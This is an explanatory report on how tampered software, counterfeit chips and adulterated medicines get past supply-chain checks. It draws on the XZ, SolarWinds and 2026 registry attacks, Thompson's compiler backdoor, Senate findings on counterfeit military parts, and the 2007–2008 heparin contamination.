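The attacker split the backdoor into two parts. Most of it was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed files for testing. The instructions that used those files appeared only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source code that distributions download. Someone who inspected the repository would have seen nothing wrong, as Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) points out. The altered versions came out in late February and on 9 March.

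Freund thought it more likely that the maintainer was directly involved than that someone had broken into the maintainer's computer, because the maintainer had discussed "fixes" for the errors on several mailing lists. Liguori (2024) replied the same day, warning that the attacker clearly had the project's signing key and could easily have altered older releases too. A valid signature on an XZ release therefore did not show that the release was safe.

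Luck played a large part in the discovery. The delay came from a slow step in the backdoor's code, and Freund would have had less reason to look if the attacker had written that step better. By his own account, he was not a security researcher. Most distributions that had adopted the altered versions had put them only in pre-release editions, so the backdoor had not yet reached most of the machines it could have. Public source code helped Freund work out what had happened once he was suspicious, but in about a month nobody had become suspicious by reading it.

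### Can clean source code produce a bad program?

In both cases, computers ran something different from what people could read. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had described a more thorough version of this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

His argument concerns compilers, the programs that translate source code into the instructions a computer runs. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler's source code so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it also inserts a secret password. The password program's source code stays clean, but every translated copy accepts the secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can still find the change.

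The attacker then adds a second rule. Compilers are programs too, and programmers often use a compiler's current version to translate its next one. When the compiler translates its own source code, the second rule inserts both rules into the result. The attacker translates this source code once, installs the resulting compiler, and deletes both rules from the source. The source code of the compiler and the password program is now clean, but the installed compiler still contains the rules and copies them into every new version of itself.

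Thompson concluded that inspecting source code cannot protect people from a program they have no other reason to trust, and that the same trick could work at lower levels, including in hardware. An expert could still reverse-engineer the finished compiler, as FireEye did with Orion, but would need tools that were themselves produced by compilers.

David A. Wheeler answered Thompson in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). His method uses a second, unrelated compiler to check the first. Call the suspect compiler *A*, its source code *S*, and the second compiler *T*, and let *T*(*S*) mean the program that *T* produces from *S*. The tester first confirms that *A* reproduces itself, so that *A*(*S*) is identical to *A*, and then carries out two translations and a comparison:

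$$B_1 = T(S), \qquad B_2 = B_1(S), \qquad B_2 \overset{?}{=} A$$

*B*₁ will differ from *A* because *T* translates *S* differently. But if *A* has not been tampered with, both are faithful translations of *S* and should behave alike. Given the same source code, they should produce the same output, and *B*₂ should match *A* bit for bit. If *A* contains rules that are missing from *S*, neither *B*₁ nor *B*₂ will have them, so *B*₂ will not match *A*.

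*T* can have faults, such as being slow or even containing some other backdoor, so long as it translates *S* correctly. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to sabotage both compilers in compatible ways. If each independently had a 1% chance of containing such sabotage, both would contain it in one case in 10,000. The chances might not be independent if the same people wrote both compilers or the same machine built them.

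A mismatch may also have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that writes the current time into its output. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source. The method would not have caught SUNSPOT, which fed an altered file to a compiler that could itself have been free of tampering.

### What do signatures, component lists and build records prove?

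Vendors and open-source projects can give buyers several kinds of evidence about software, including code signatures. A signature shows that someone with access to the vendor's key approved this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. This protects well against a criminal who replaces the file on a download site. It doesn't show whether the software was compromised before signing, as Orion was, or whether the person using the key was honest, which was the problem with XZ.

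A software bill of materials lists the components in a program and their versions. It is most useful after someone has discovered a bad component. On the day of Freund's message, an organization with complete lists could have searched them for the two altered XZ versions instead of searching its machines. Before that day, a correct list would have included XZ 5.6.1 with no sign that it was dangerous. Orion's list would have shown the altered component under its usual name, because the intruders had added their code to a genuine SolarWinds component.

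Build provenance is a signed record of which source code went into a program and which system built it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, sets standards for these records. At Level 2, a hosted build service produces and authenticates the record, so an impostor who uploads a fake package cannot show that it came from the real project. Level 3 also requires the service to stop builds from affecting one another or accessing the signing keys.

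In May 2026 an attack on TanStack, a collection of tools for web developers, showed that packages with accurate provenance records can still be malicious. An outsider used a proposed change to plant altered files in storage that the project's official release process later reused. The release process then ran the attacker's code, which took over the project's publishing identity and released 84 malicious package files. The files carried valid provenance records with the correct repository and build process.

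In its analysis of the attack, SLSA (2026) argues that a Level 3 build service would have blocked this route, whereas the records from npm, the public registry that distributed the packages, meet only Level 2. The project is defending its own standard, but the argument is plausible because Level 3 specifically forbids one build from contaminating files that another will use. SLSA concedes that even a Level 3 record cannot show that the source code was written in good faith. Level 3 might not have protected Orion's customers either, because the intruders were operating on the build server itself, and a record from that server would probably have listed the clean source code and the usual machine.

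Provenance is more useful to buyers who check it against other facts, such as whether the run that published a package succeeded. Standard tools for checking provenance do not check this. Both TanStack runs that published malicious packages failed, because one of the project's own tests caught a problem after the attacker's code had already published them. SLSA suggests that an alarm for packages from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes.

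A reproducible build gives stronger evidence about the build system. A program is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. An independent party can then rebuild the program elsewhere and compare the files. This test would have exposed SUNSPOT's changes if the second builder had used the clean source code on a clean machine. SolarWinds adopted a version of this test after the attack. It now builds its software in three separate environments with different login credentials and compares the results, so an intruder would have to alter all three in the same way to avoid detection.

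SolarWinds' customers cannot repeat the comparison without the source code, so they have to trust the company to do it. Anyone can repeat it for open-source software, but the result depends on which files the second builder starts from. Two people who both built XZ from the altered release archive could have produced matching copies of the backdoor. If one had built from the repository, the copies would have differed, because the instructions that activated the backdoor were missing there. An attacker with a maintainer's powers could make the copies match by adding those instructions to the repository. The comparison would also miss a backdoor inserted by a sabotaged compiler that both builders used, which is the problem Thompson described.

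Few buyers have the staff to check all this evidence for every component. SLSA proposes that a trusted verifier examine the records and publish one signed summary for everyone else. This would be much less work, but the verifier's mistakes would affect every buyer who relied on it.

### Has detection improved?

In 2026, specialists found several altered packages within minutes. On 17 November someone published two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The toolkit worked as usual while the added code collected passwords and access tokens. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), three security companies caught the malicious releases, but none could explain how the attacker got the right to publish.

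PyPI quarantined the first malicious release after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked to push login-stealing malware* (2026). Two minutes later the attacker uploaded another, which stayed up for about eight minutes. TechRadar estimated about 150 downloads, based on the package's normal traffic of 287 an hour. At that rate, the combined 39 minutes would give about 187, but both figures are guesses at the actual number of downloads.

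On 8 October, researchers caught a malicious release of Tensorlake, a package for running AI agents, about 11 minutes after publication. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) puts the package's usual traffic at 12,000 downloads a week, or about 13 every 11 minutes. In the TanStack attack, outsiders raised the alarm within roughly 20 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026).

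Software downloaded directly from vendors' websites fared worse that year. From 8 April 2026, attackers distributed altered installers for Daemon Tools, a program that imitates disk drives, through its official site and with its maker's valid signature. Kaspersky (2026), the security company that discovered the attack, said it had gone unnoticed for about a month. The installers reached users in more than 100 countries, but Kaspersky saw the attackers take the attack further on just over ten machines. This resembles the Orion attack on a smaller scale. The Hacker News (2026) lists three other software suppliers that attackers had breached since January: eScan, Notepad++ and CPUID.

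| Altered software | Where users got it | Time until discovery | What the added code did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion, 2020 | Vendor's update site | Almost nine months | Stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then let intruders into selected networks |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Open-source releases | About a month | Interfered with remote logins and slowed them down |
| Daemon Tools, 2026 | Vendor's website | About four weeks | Gave attackers remote control, which they used further on a few machines |
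| TanStack, 2026 | Public registry | About 20 minutes | Stole credentials on installation and spread to other packages |
| Tensorlake, 2026 | Public registry | About 11 minutes | Stole credentials on installation and tried to spread |
| agent-framework, 2026 | Public registry | 31 minutes to quarantine | Stole credentials whenever Python started |

More people could inspect the software in the registry attacks than in the Orion attack. Anyone can download a new package from PyPI or npm as soon as it appears, and several companies scan them commercially. A vendor's closed update reaches fewer people, many of whom install it because they trust the vendor. Kaspersky found the Daemon Tools attack after the software had spread, using data about activity on users' machines.

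The registry attacks were also much easier to spot. A scanner that runs a package for a minute will detect code that searches for passwords on installation, but SUNBURST would still have been inactive at that point. Because the 2026 packages were both more public and more conspicuous, the table cannot show how much each difference contributed. XZ is the closest example of a well-hidden attack on widely available code, and it lasted about a month before an engineer found it by accident. That is only one case, but it suggests that having many potential inspectors does not guarantee quick discovery of well-hidden code.

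Registry scanners seem to catch conspicuous thefts quickly. Whether they have become faster is harder to say without times for similar thefts in earlier years. The gap between Tensorlake's 11 minutes and Orion's 264 days mostly reflects the difference between conspicuous theft and covert spying.

Attackers may need only a few minutes to succeed. In May 2026 a malicious version of Nx Console, an add-on for a popular code editor, was available for roughly 18 minutes. GitHub, the code-hosting company, identified it as the starting point for the theft of about 3,800 of its internal repositories, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Attackers who can profit this fast have little reason to spend months on concealment, so the fast detection of their packages is weak evidence about whether a patient attacker would be caught.

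Buyers can still benefit from the scanners' speed. An organization that waited one day before installing any new registry release would have avoided the malicious TanStack, Tensorlake and agent-framework packages. It would also have received urgent security fixes a day late. It would have had to wait almost nine months to avoid the altered Orion updates this way.

Counts of known attacks also leave out those nobody has found yet. If someone had planted a backdoor on 17 November 2026 and it took as long to find as the one in Orion, it would be found in August 2027. Any average detection time calculated before then would include that autumn's easily noticed attacks but omit this one, making detection look faster than it is.

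Comparing different security firms' lists does not show how many malicious packages all of them miss. Suppose two firms each find 50 malicious packages in a year, and 40 of these are on both lists. A standard way to estimate the total is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, which gives 62.5. The firms found 60 between them, so this suggests they missed only two or three. But the method assumes that one firm's chance of finding a package does not depend on whether the other found it. If another 40 packages contain backdoors that neither firm's scanner can detect, the lists and the estimate will be the same.

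The scanners are software too, and attackers have reason to target them. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise and the 2026 TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a criminal group compromised the open-source repository of Trivy, a popular program that checks other software for vulnerabilities, to harvest credentials. An organization that used an altered copy to check its software would have given the attackers access to its systems.

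## How do counterfeit or altered chips get into finished equipment?

Chips reach buyers one shipment at a time, whereas a software vendor can send a backdoor to every customer in one update. People who tamper with chips usually just want to sell an old or cheap part for the price of a new one. A counterfeit part is one sold under a false identity, origin, age or grade. Many counterfeit chips were made by the company named on them but come from scrapped equipment, so they may work when they arrive.

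Some of the most detailed public evidence concerns US military equipment. In 2011 the Senate Armed Services Committee went through defense contractors' purchase orders, invoices and test reports and traced about 100 cases of suspect parts back through the chain of sellers. It presented its early findings at a hearing that November, published as *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012).

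### From scrapped boards to new labels

Thomas Sharpe, a vice president of the parts distributor SMT Corporation, told the committee about a visit to the Chinese city of Shantou in 2008. Scrapped circuit boards arrived there from the United States and elsewhere. Workers removed the chips, washed them in a river and dried them on the bank. Counterfeiters sand the old part number and date code off such chips, hide the scratches under a new black coating, and print new markings. These may show a later date, a faster speed or a wider temperature range than the originals. Traders in Shenzhen sell the chips from market stalls and online.

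Sharpe's interpreter told him that local manufacturers knowingly bought counterfeits for 70% less than authentic parts, and accepted that up to 15% might not work. Even if 15% fail, a manufacturer pays only about 35% of the authentic price for each working chip. Sellers told brokers abroad that the same chips were new. These figures are secondhand, and the committee's staff could not investigate in mainland China because the Chinese government refused them visas.

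Defense contractors buy from brokers largely because military equipment stays in use after manufacturers stop making its chips. A chip may be in production for 18 months, while the aircraft that uses it stays in service for 18 years or longer. Military orders are often too small to keep a production line open, so a contractor repairing an old system may have to search the open market for parts.

Buyers who avoid obsolete parts can still end up with counterfeits. ERAI, a private company, collects reports of counterfeit and faulty components from across the electronics industry. According to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*, 60% of the parts reported to ERAI that year were obsolete, but 36% were still in production. Buyers sometimes turn to brokers for current parts too, for example when the manufacturer has a long waiting list.

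### How suspect parts reached military aircraft

One of the committee's cases concerned transistors in a night-vision and targeting system for the Navy's SH-60B helicopter. Huajie Electronics in Shenzhen sold them to a British distributor, Pivotal Electronics, which sold them to E-Warehouse in California. In April 2008, E-Warehouse sold them to Thomson Broadcast in Massachusetts. Thomson later sent them to a recycling company, TCG, mixed with 72 pounds of surplus stock that it described as electronic scrap.

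TCG, also a parts distributor, sold the transistors as new in July 2010 because they seemed to be in their original packaging. The buyer was Texas Spectrum, a defense subcontractor, which built them into filters for Raytheon. Raytheon installed the filters in three of the targeting systems. One of those systems went to the USS Gridley, a warship in the Pacific.

TCG also offered parts from the same lot to two other customers, who rejected them because of their condition. A laboratory working for one of them told TCG that the parts were suspect, but TCG did not tell Texas Spectrum. Raytheon learned of the problem only when the committee told it in 2011. The manufacturer named on the transistors told the committee it believed they were not its products.

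In a second case, the buyer had paid for an inspection. BAE Systems hired a California company, Tandex Test Labs, to find about 300 chips for an ice detector on the Navy's P-8A aircraft and screen them for signs of counterfeiting. Tandex screened the first 50 and sent the other 250 or so without inspecting them. In December 2009, a chip fell out of its socket and was found loose inside the detector. BAE then discovered that chips from the same lot, which should have been identical, differed in size. It told Boeing, the aircraft's manufacturer, in January 2010. Boeing told the Navy in August 2011, after the committee asked about the parts.

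A third case involved memory chips for cockpit displays in the C-27J and other military aircraft. The Chinese supplier picked 18 chips and sent them to the distributor for testing. All 18 were authentic. The supplier then sold more than 10,000 others, which L-3 Communications accepted without further tests. The sampling formula assumes random selection, so it does not apply when the seller chooses the sample. If 27% of the chips had been detectably bad and the buyer had picked 18 at random, all 18 would have passed only about one time in 290.

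Counterfeiters can also exploit how buyers sample chips. Some chips come on long reels, and buyers often test a few from the beginning, middle and end. A counterfeiter can buy one authentic reel, cut it up and splice pieces into those three places on several counterfeit reels.

L-3 found the bad memory chips because it kept records of failures. In November 2010 it noticed that the failure rate for this chip had risen from 8.5% to 27%. Without the earlier rate, its engineers might have attributed the failures to chance. L-3 had already installed chips from the lot in more than 500 display units, according to the hearing, or more than 400, according to the committee's final report as quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

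### How common are counterfeit parts?

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) said it had found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits, involving more than a million parts supplied by more than 650 companies. The cases covered two years and came from a number of large contractors and their testing companies, so they are not an estimate for the whole industry.

The committee traced more than 70% of the suspect parts in the cases it followed to China. Britain and Canada came next, though in some of those cases Chinese parts were only resold there. The committee chose which cases to trace, so the share for all 1,800 could be higher or lower. But contractors, chip manufacturers and brokers also told investigators that China was the main source, so the evidence for that is still strong.

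The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested the market by inventing a company to buy parts (*DOD Supply Chain*, 2012). The company joined two online trading platforms, neither of which contacted its references. GAO's investigators asked for new parts in their original packaging and bought from sellers among those offering the lowest prices.

| What GAO ordered | Purchases | What arrived |
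|---|---|---|
| Obsolete or rare parts with real part numbers | 7 | All suspect counterfeit |
| Real parts with dates after production had ended | 5 | All suspect counterfeit |
| Parts with numbers that no manufacturer had used | 4 | Parts supplied under the invalid numbers |

Forty sellers offered to supply the nonexistent parts. The invalid part numbers were close to real ones, so a careless seller might have ignored the difference. But when investigators made up a number that did not resemble any real part number, a seller offered to supply that part too.

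All 16 purchases came from sellers in China. GAO warns that such a small sample cannot show how common counterfeits are. Choosing low prices also probably made counterfeits more likely. SMT, Sharpe's company, tested the parts. It sells inspected parts, so it benefits when buyers worry about counterfeits. Its findings still seem credible, because manufacturers confirmed that some of the parts had impossible dates.

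Recent counts are harder to interpret. Firms reported 748 parts to ERAI in 2025, and Akhoundov classifies about 69% of them as suspect counterfeits. That was 29% fewer than the 1,055 parts in Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*, but the 2024 count included a single batch of 248 from the US government. Without that batch, the total fell about 7%.

The number of reported counterfeits depends on how many people look for them and choose to report them. Independent distributors and test laboratories sent in about 80% of ERAI's reports for 2025, while equipment manufacturers sent in less than 1%. Manufacturers probably encounter more bad parts than this share suggests, but detect them less often or report them elsewhere.

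The government's own system has the same weakness. Contractors and agencies can report suspect parts to a shared database called GIDEP, but it received only 271 reports in 2009 and 2010, the period in which the committee found its 1,800 cases. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) counted 526 reports over the next five fiscal years, or about 105 a year. Officials told GAO that congressional attention had increased reporting and that better buying practices had partly caused a later decline. A low count can therefore mean fewer counterfeits or less reporting.

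### What each test misses

The table lists the main tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The order can vary, since a full electrical test at extreme temperatures may cost more than opening a few samples.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the part, with or without a microscope | Scratches, bent pins, uneven colors, poor logos | Careful re-marking |
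| Wiping it with solvents | False ink and new coatings | Coatings that resist the solvent |
| X-ray | A chip of the wrong size, or different chips in one batch | Used chips of the right type |
| Electrical testing | Dead parts and parts that do the wrong job | Used chips that still work |
| Opening the package | Another company's chip, or a mixture of versions | The right chip with a false date |

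Counterfeiters learn what buyers look for. Acetone removes many false coatings, but in 2009 SMT reported a new coating that acetone did not affect. Laboratories can use a stronger chemical, Dynasolve, on such coatings. On one part that GAO bought, Dynasolve uncovered a different manufacturer's name and a different part number. In 2011, SMT reported that counterfeiters had found a way to remove markings without recoating the surface.

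An X-ray shows the outline of the silicon chip and its wires without damaging the part. It can reveal that a batch contains different chips, as it did with some of GAO's purchases. But a chip taken from an old computer may look identical to a new one of the same design. A cheaper grade may also look the same as an expensive one, because manufacturers can make both to one design and sort them by performance.

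Electrical testing measures what a chip does, but many suspect counterfeits pass it. Akhoundov found that 24% of the suspect counterfeits reported in 2025 had passed electrical tests and 12% had failed, so two thirds of those with a reported result passed. He thinks the true share is higher because firms often leave successful tests out of their reports. But the reported share is also biased upward, because ERAI does not class a part as a suspect counterfeit if an electrical failure is the only evidence against it.

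Some engineers argue that a used part is good enough if it passes testing. A Boeing engineer told the committee that many used parts are about as reliable as new ones, and L-3's chief engineer for the C-27J said the company's system tests would show whether a part worked. Xilinx, whose chips the P-8A counterfeits imitated, replied that heat from removing a chip may cause damage that stays hidden for an unknown time. Chip manufacturers have reason to stress the danger because they lose sales when customers reuse old parts, but the head of the Missile Defense Agency, a customer, gave the committee the same warning. The hearing record gives no failure rates for re-marked chips in general, so the size of the added risk is unclear.

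Opening the package lets a laboratory read the markings on the silicon. The silicon in one of GAO's memory chips had a competitor's name and the wrong part number on it. But this test can miss a false date. Another of GAO's memory chips had the right silicon and a date code from 2007, but the manufacturer had last shipped that part in 2003, according to its sales records.

### Who may sell to the military, and who pays for mistakes?

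Because no test catches every counterfeit, the US Defense Department also restricts where its contractors can buy. A standard contract clause, *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), defines an authorized supplier as one with a contract or written permission from the manufacturer to sell the part. An authorized aftermarket manufacturer may make the part from the original company's designs, which gives buyers a safer source after the original company stops making it.

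According to National Law Review, contractors must look for parts in a set order. If a part is in production or in stock at an approved source, they must buy it from the manufacturer, an authorized supplier, or a seller that gets its parts only from these sources. If it is neither, they can use another supplier that they have vetted themselves. If they have to buy from any other source or cannot confirm that a part is new, they must notify the government and inspect, test and authenticate the part. Under a 2018 rule, the Department of Defense can audit and reject a supplier that a contractor has approved if there is credible evidence that the supplier has provided counterfeits.

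Larger contractors must also have a system for detecting counterfeits and pass the requirement down to subcontractors at every level, according to the Department of Defense's *DFARS Detection and Avoidance of Counterfeit Electronic Parts Final Rule*. Contracts reserved for small businesses leave this clause out, according to CustomsMobile's *Contract clauses*, a December 2025 copy of the regulations.

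The sourcing rules would have discouraged purchases like the one from TCG, but they depend on paperwork. A dishonest broker can forge certificates as well as date codes, and a contractor needs the manufacturer's help to check a certificate.

The Senate Armed Services Committee also objected to the government paying for contractors' mistakes. In 2010 the Missile Defense Agency learned that Honeywell had put suspect memory chips into computers for THAAD, a missile defense system. Replacing them cost taxpayers nearly $2.7 million. Raytheon and BAE, meanwhile, had terms that made their own suppliers pay for faulty goods. The committee concluded that contractors had little incentive to look for counterfeits if they could bill the government for replacing them.

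Congress changed the law at the end of 2011 so that contractors generally cannot charge the government for counterfeit parts or for replacing them. Contractors are exempt if they have an approved detection system, followed the sourcing rules and reported the problem promptly. National Law Review describes the rules as close to "strict liability", meaning that a contractor must pay even when it is not at fault. The exception makes the rules considerably less strict and gives contractors a reason to report counterfeits they find in their own equipment.

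The Defense Department is now rewriting its purchasing rules. HKA, a consulting firm, reports that 31 temporary changes took effect on 1 February 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow during the year. One, set out in the department's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 46*, revises the quality assurance rules, so the details of the rules on counterfeits may change too.

### Could someone alter the chip's design?

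Counterfeiters rework finished chips, which leaves traces such as sanding marks and false labels. Someone at the factory could alter a circuit while making the chip and leave none of these traces. An authorized supplier could then sell the altered chip with genuine paperwork.

GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) cites a Pentagon strategy that lists "back doors" among the risks of buying technology from rival countries. The Pentagon does not always know which of its purchases come from those countries. GAO recommended that it study the benefits and difficulties of asking contractors where their goods come from. As of January 2026, GAO still listed that recommendation as open.

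Some alterations would not show under an optical microscope because they leave the shapes and wiring of the circuit unchanged. To make a transistor, the factory adds tiny amounts of other elements, called dopants, to a patch of silicon. The choice of dopant affects how the patch conducts electricity. By changing the dopants in a few places, an attacker could make part of the circuit give the same output whatever the input.

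Suppose an attacker did this to a circuit that produces random numbers for secret keys. A good circuit might choose among 2¹²⁸ possible keys, far too many for anyone to try. If the alteration fixed all but 40 of the 128 bits, about 1.1 trillion keys would remain, and a computer testing a billion a second could try them all in about 18 minutes. The chip could scramble the numbers before releasing them, so they would still look random to a buyer who tested them.

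Extra circuitry is easier to find than a change of dopants. A laboratory that strips down a chip can compare electron-microscope images of each layer with the layout, the drawing that the designer sent to the factory. Software has to do most of the comparison because a chip can contain millions of small circuits. If the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 circuits on a chip with five million, the staff would have to examine 500 false alarms. Smaller features are also harder to photograph clearly.

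This comparison shows only whether the factory followed the layout. If the designer put a backdoor in the layout, the chip will still match it, much as build provenance can accurately record that software was built from malicious source code.

Most buyers do not have the chip's layout, because chip companies guard it as a trade secret. Buyers can still compare chips of the same model obtained through different channels. Differences in the images, power use or timing may reveal that someone altered one batch. But if the factory altered every chip, the buyer would have no unaltered one for comparison. The buyer's best protection may then be to limit what the chip can do, for example by keeping the machine off the internet or by combining random numbers from two chips made by unrelated manufacturers.

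### Accusations that buyers could not settle

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on server circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it. Supermicro later said that an outside firm had examined its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting.

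Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, which counts against the story. But examining a sample could not rule it out, because an attacker might have altered only the boards going to a few chosen customers. If 30 boards in 100,000 were altered, a laboratory that examined 100 at random would have only a 3% chance of finding one. A company with Supermicro servers could open its own machines, but its staff would need to know what every component should look like.

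In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chip designer, to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. The regulator did not publish technical evidence that buyers could have used to check the claim.

Nvidia had reason to deny a backdoor whether or not one existed, so buyers could learn little from its denial. The Chinese government also had a reason to raise doubts, since it wanted companies to buy more domestic chips. A company choosing between the H20 and a Chinese alternative could test how fast each one ran, but without either chip's layout it had no practical way to tell which was safer.

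## How do adulterated and substandard medicines pass quality control?

Chip buyers choose which tests to run, but medicines sold in the United States have to pass published ones. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), a private standards body, sets the strength and purity of each medicine and the methods for measuring them. A medicine that fails is considered adulterated under the law, according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010). Publishing the tests gives honest manufacturers a common target, but it also lets a dishonest supplier learn exactly which tests a substitute has to pass.

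In ordinary use, adulteration means replacing or diluting an ingredient with a cheaper or harmful one. A substandard medicine is an authorized one that fails its quality specification, whether or not anyone intended the failure. A cough syrup can be both if its maker unknowingly buys an adulterated ingredient. But an adulterated medicine can meet its specification, as heparin did in 2007.

### Heparin's route from pigs to patients

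Heparin prevents blood clots, and doctors give it before heart surgery and during dialysis. Most of it comes from pig intestines, and China is the main source because it has large pig herds. Small workshops there extract crude heparin. Traders called consolidators buy batches from many workshops and mix them into larger lots, which factories refine into the active ingredient. A drug company then adds sterile liquid and fills the vials. After the mixing, nobody can tell from a vial which workshops its contents came from.

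Baxter Healthcare, which made about half of US heparin, bought the active ingredient from a factory in Changzhou run by Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL). Pew's *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012) describes how several checks on this factory failed. Baxter began using the factory in 2004 but relied on another company's earlier assessment and did not audit it itself until 2007. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the factory without inspecting it, partly because staff confused it with another site in their database. China classed the factory as a chemical plant, so the Chinese drug regulator probably did not oversee it.

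Someone further up the supply chain added oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS) to the heparin. Chemists can make OSCS from chondroitin sulfate, a cheap arthritis supplement that comes from animal cartilage. Heparin cost nearly 100 times as much to produce as OSCS, so a supplier who replaced a fifth of its heparin with OSCS would cut its ingredient costs by almost 20%. One industry insider estimated that the sellers used one to three tons of OSCS and made $1 million to $3 million.

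The FDA believes they did it for money. Disease had reduced China's pig herds, and the cost of heparin more than doubled between May and November 2007. The higher cost would have made dilution more tempting, but it does not explain how the adulteration started. GAO reports that SPL tested its supplies retrospectively in 2008 and found contamination dating back to 2006. Some patients may therefore have received OSCS long before anyone suspected the drug.

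Nobody has publicly identified who contaminated the heparin. Two consolidators refused to give FDA inspectors full access, and one of them would not show its laboratory or records. The FDA marked both inspections "no action indicated" because it thought it lacked the evidence to block their products. Chinese officials had also sealed some companies' heparin, so at least one company could not work out which of its suppliers had sent contaminated material.

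### Why the clotting test passed it

Natural heparin is a mixture of many similar chains of different lengths, so chemists could not just check for one molecule. The old standard instead compared how well a sample and a known control prevented clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* identifies the flaw in this test as the assumption that contaminated heparin would be weaker. The contaminant OSCS also slows clotting, so heparin containing it could pass.

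Suppose a share *x* of a batch is a substitute, and the substitute has *r* times the strength of heparin in the clotting test. If the two effects simply add up, the strength of the batch compared with pure heparin is

$$P = (1-x) + rx$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of a batch of heparin is replaced with another substance. If the substance is inert, the batch has 80% of the proper strength. If it is half as strong as heparin, the batch has 90%. A laboratory that accepted anything from 90% upward would reject the first batch and pass the second. Batches of a natural product also vary in strength, so a supplier could start with an unusually strong one and dilute it to the required strength.

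GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2011) groups heparin with pet food adulterated with melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. Laboratories often estimate protein by measuring nitrogen, so adding melamine makes food appear to contain more protein than it does.

### How patients' reactions gave the first warning

On 4 January 2008, two children at St. Louis Children's Hospital had life-threatening allergic reactions during dialysis. Washington University in St. Louis' *Drama in the Dialysis Unit* describes how their eyes, lips and tongues swelled and their blood pressure fell. Hospital records showed two similar incidents in November.

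At first, the dialysis equipment seemed a more likely cause than heparin. Alexis Elward, an infectious-disease specialist at the hospital, noticed that the reactions began as soon as the patients' blood reached the dialysis tubing, and the FDA also initially thought a medical device was responsible. To protect the children, the hospital sensibly changed the equipment, the water source and the medicines, including the brand of heparin, and moved the clinic to another part of the building. But if the reactions stopped, nobody would know which change had stopped them. Elward also knew that the hospital had too few cases to find the cause statistically.

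The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared data from 21 dialysis centers that had reported reactions and 23 that had not. According to NEJM Clinician, all the centers with reactions had Baxter heparin, but only one of the others did. Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January.

The investigators studied 152 reactions but knew which lot the patient had received in only 54. In 52 of these, the lot was contaminated. Clinics did not routinely record lot numbers when they gave heparin, so in most cases the investigators knew only which lots had been on the premises.

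In early February, Baxter wanted to recall almost all of its heparin. The FDA asked it to wait until APP Pharmaceuticals, the other large manufacturer, could supply nearly the whole country. For about three weeks, some doctors had to keep using heparin that might be contaminated, because patients would also have died without any. The FDA advised them to give the lowest dose possible, as slowly as acceptable, and to watch for reactions. Baxter extended the recall on 29 February.

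Elsewhere, patients' reactions gave little or no warning. At least ten countries, including the United States, found OSCS in their heparin, but only the United States and Germany saw a rise in reactions. One possible reason is that American doctors often inject a full dose quickly, which makes a dangerous drop in blood pressure more likely. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* reports that researchers in Brazil found about 5% OSCS in some of their own hospital's heparin, but that none of the patients who received it had reacted. A hospital that relied on patients' reactions to detect contamination would have kept using it. The researchers suspect that the OSCS had changed chemically in transit or storage and become less harmful.

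### How chemists found OSCS and changed the standard

By late February 2008, the FDA and outside scientists could tell contaminated heparin from clean heparin, though they did not yet know what was contaminating it. The FDA published the screening methods on 6 March and identified the contaminant as OSCS on 17 March, about ten weeks after the reactions in St. Louis.

One method was nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). The chemist puts a sample in a strong magnetic field and exposes it to radio waves. Hydrogen atoms respond at slightly different frequencies depending on the atoms around them, so each substance produces its own pattern of peaks. OSCS added a peak that pure heparin lacks. The other method, capillary electrophoresis, uses an electric field to pull molecules through a very thin tube. OSCS has more sulfate groups than heparin, and so more negative charge, which makes it move at a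 different speed. To confirm the result, the researchers made OSCS from ordinary chondroitin sulfate and matched it to the contaminant.

The USP added both methods to its heparin standard within about three months. In October 2009 it kept NMR but replaced electrophoresis with chromatography, which separates molecules by how strongly they stick to a material. Chromatography can detect OSCS when it makes up as little as 0.1% of a sample. The USP also replaced the clotting test with one that measures heparin's effect on two clotting proteins.

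Adulterators can read the new standard, as they could the old one, but a substitute would now have to resemble heparin in structure and charge as well as in its effect on blood, which should be much harder and probably more expensive. NMR can also reveal contaminants that nobody was looking for, if enough of the contaminant is present and its peaks do not overlap with heparin's.

### Why the death counts differ

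Published counts of the deaths differ widely. By April 2008 the CDC had linked 81 deaths to Baxter's heparin, according to NEJM Clinician. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* gives more than 100 for North America. Two doctors, Kevin Schulman and Arthur Kellermann, give 238 for the United States in a March 2026 journal article, *Substandard Generic Drugs*. Clark-Joseph (2026) attached the article to *Poisoned Pills*, his testimony to a US Senate committee.

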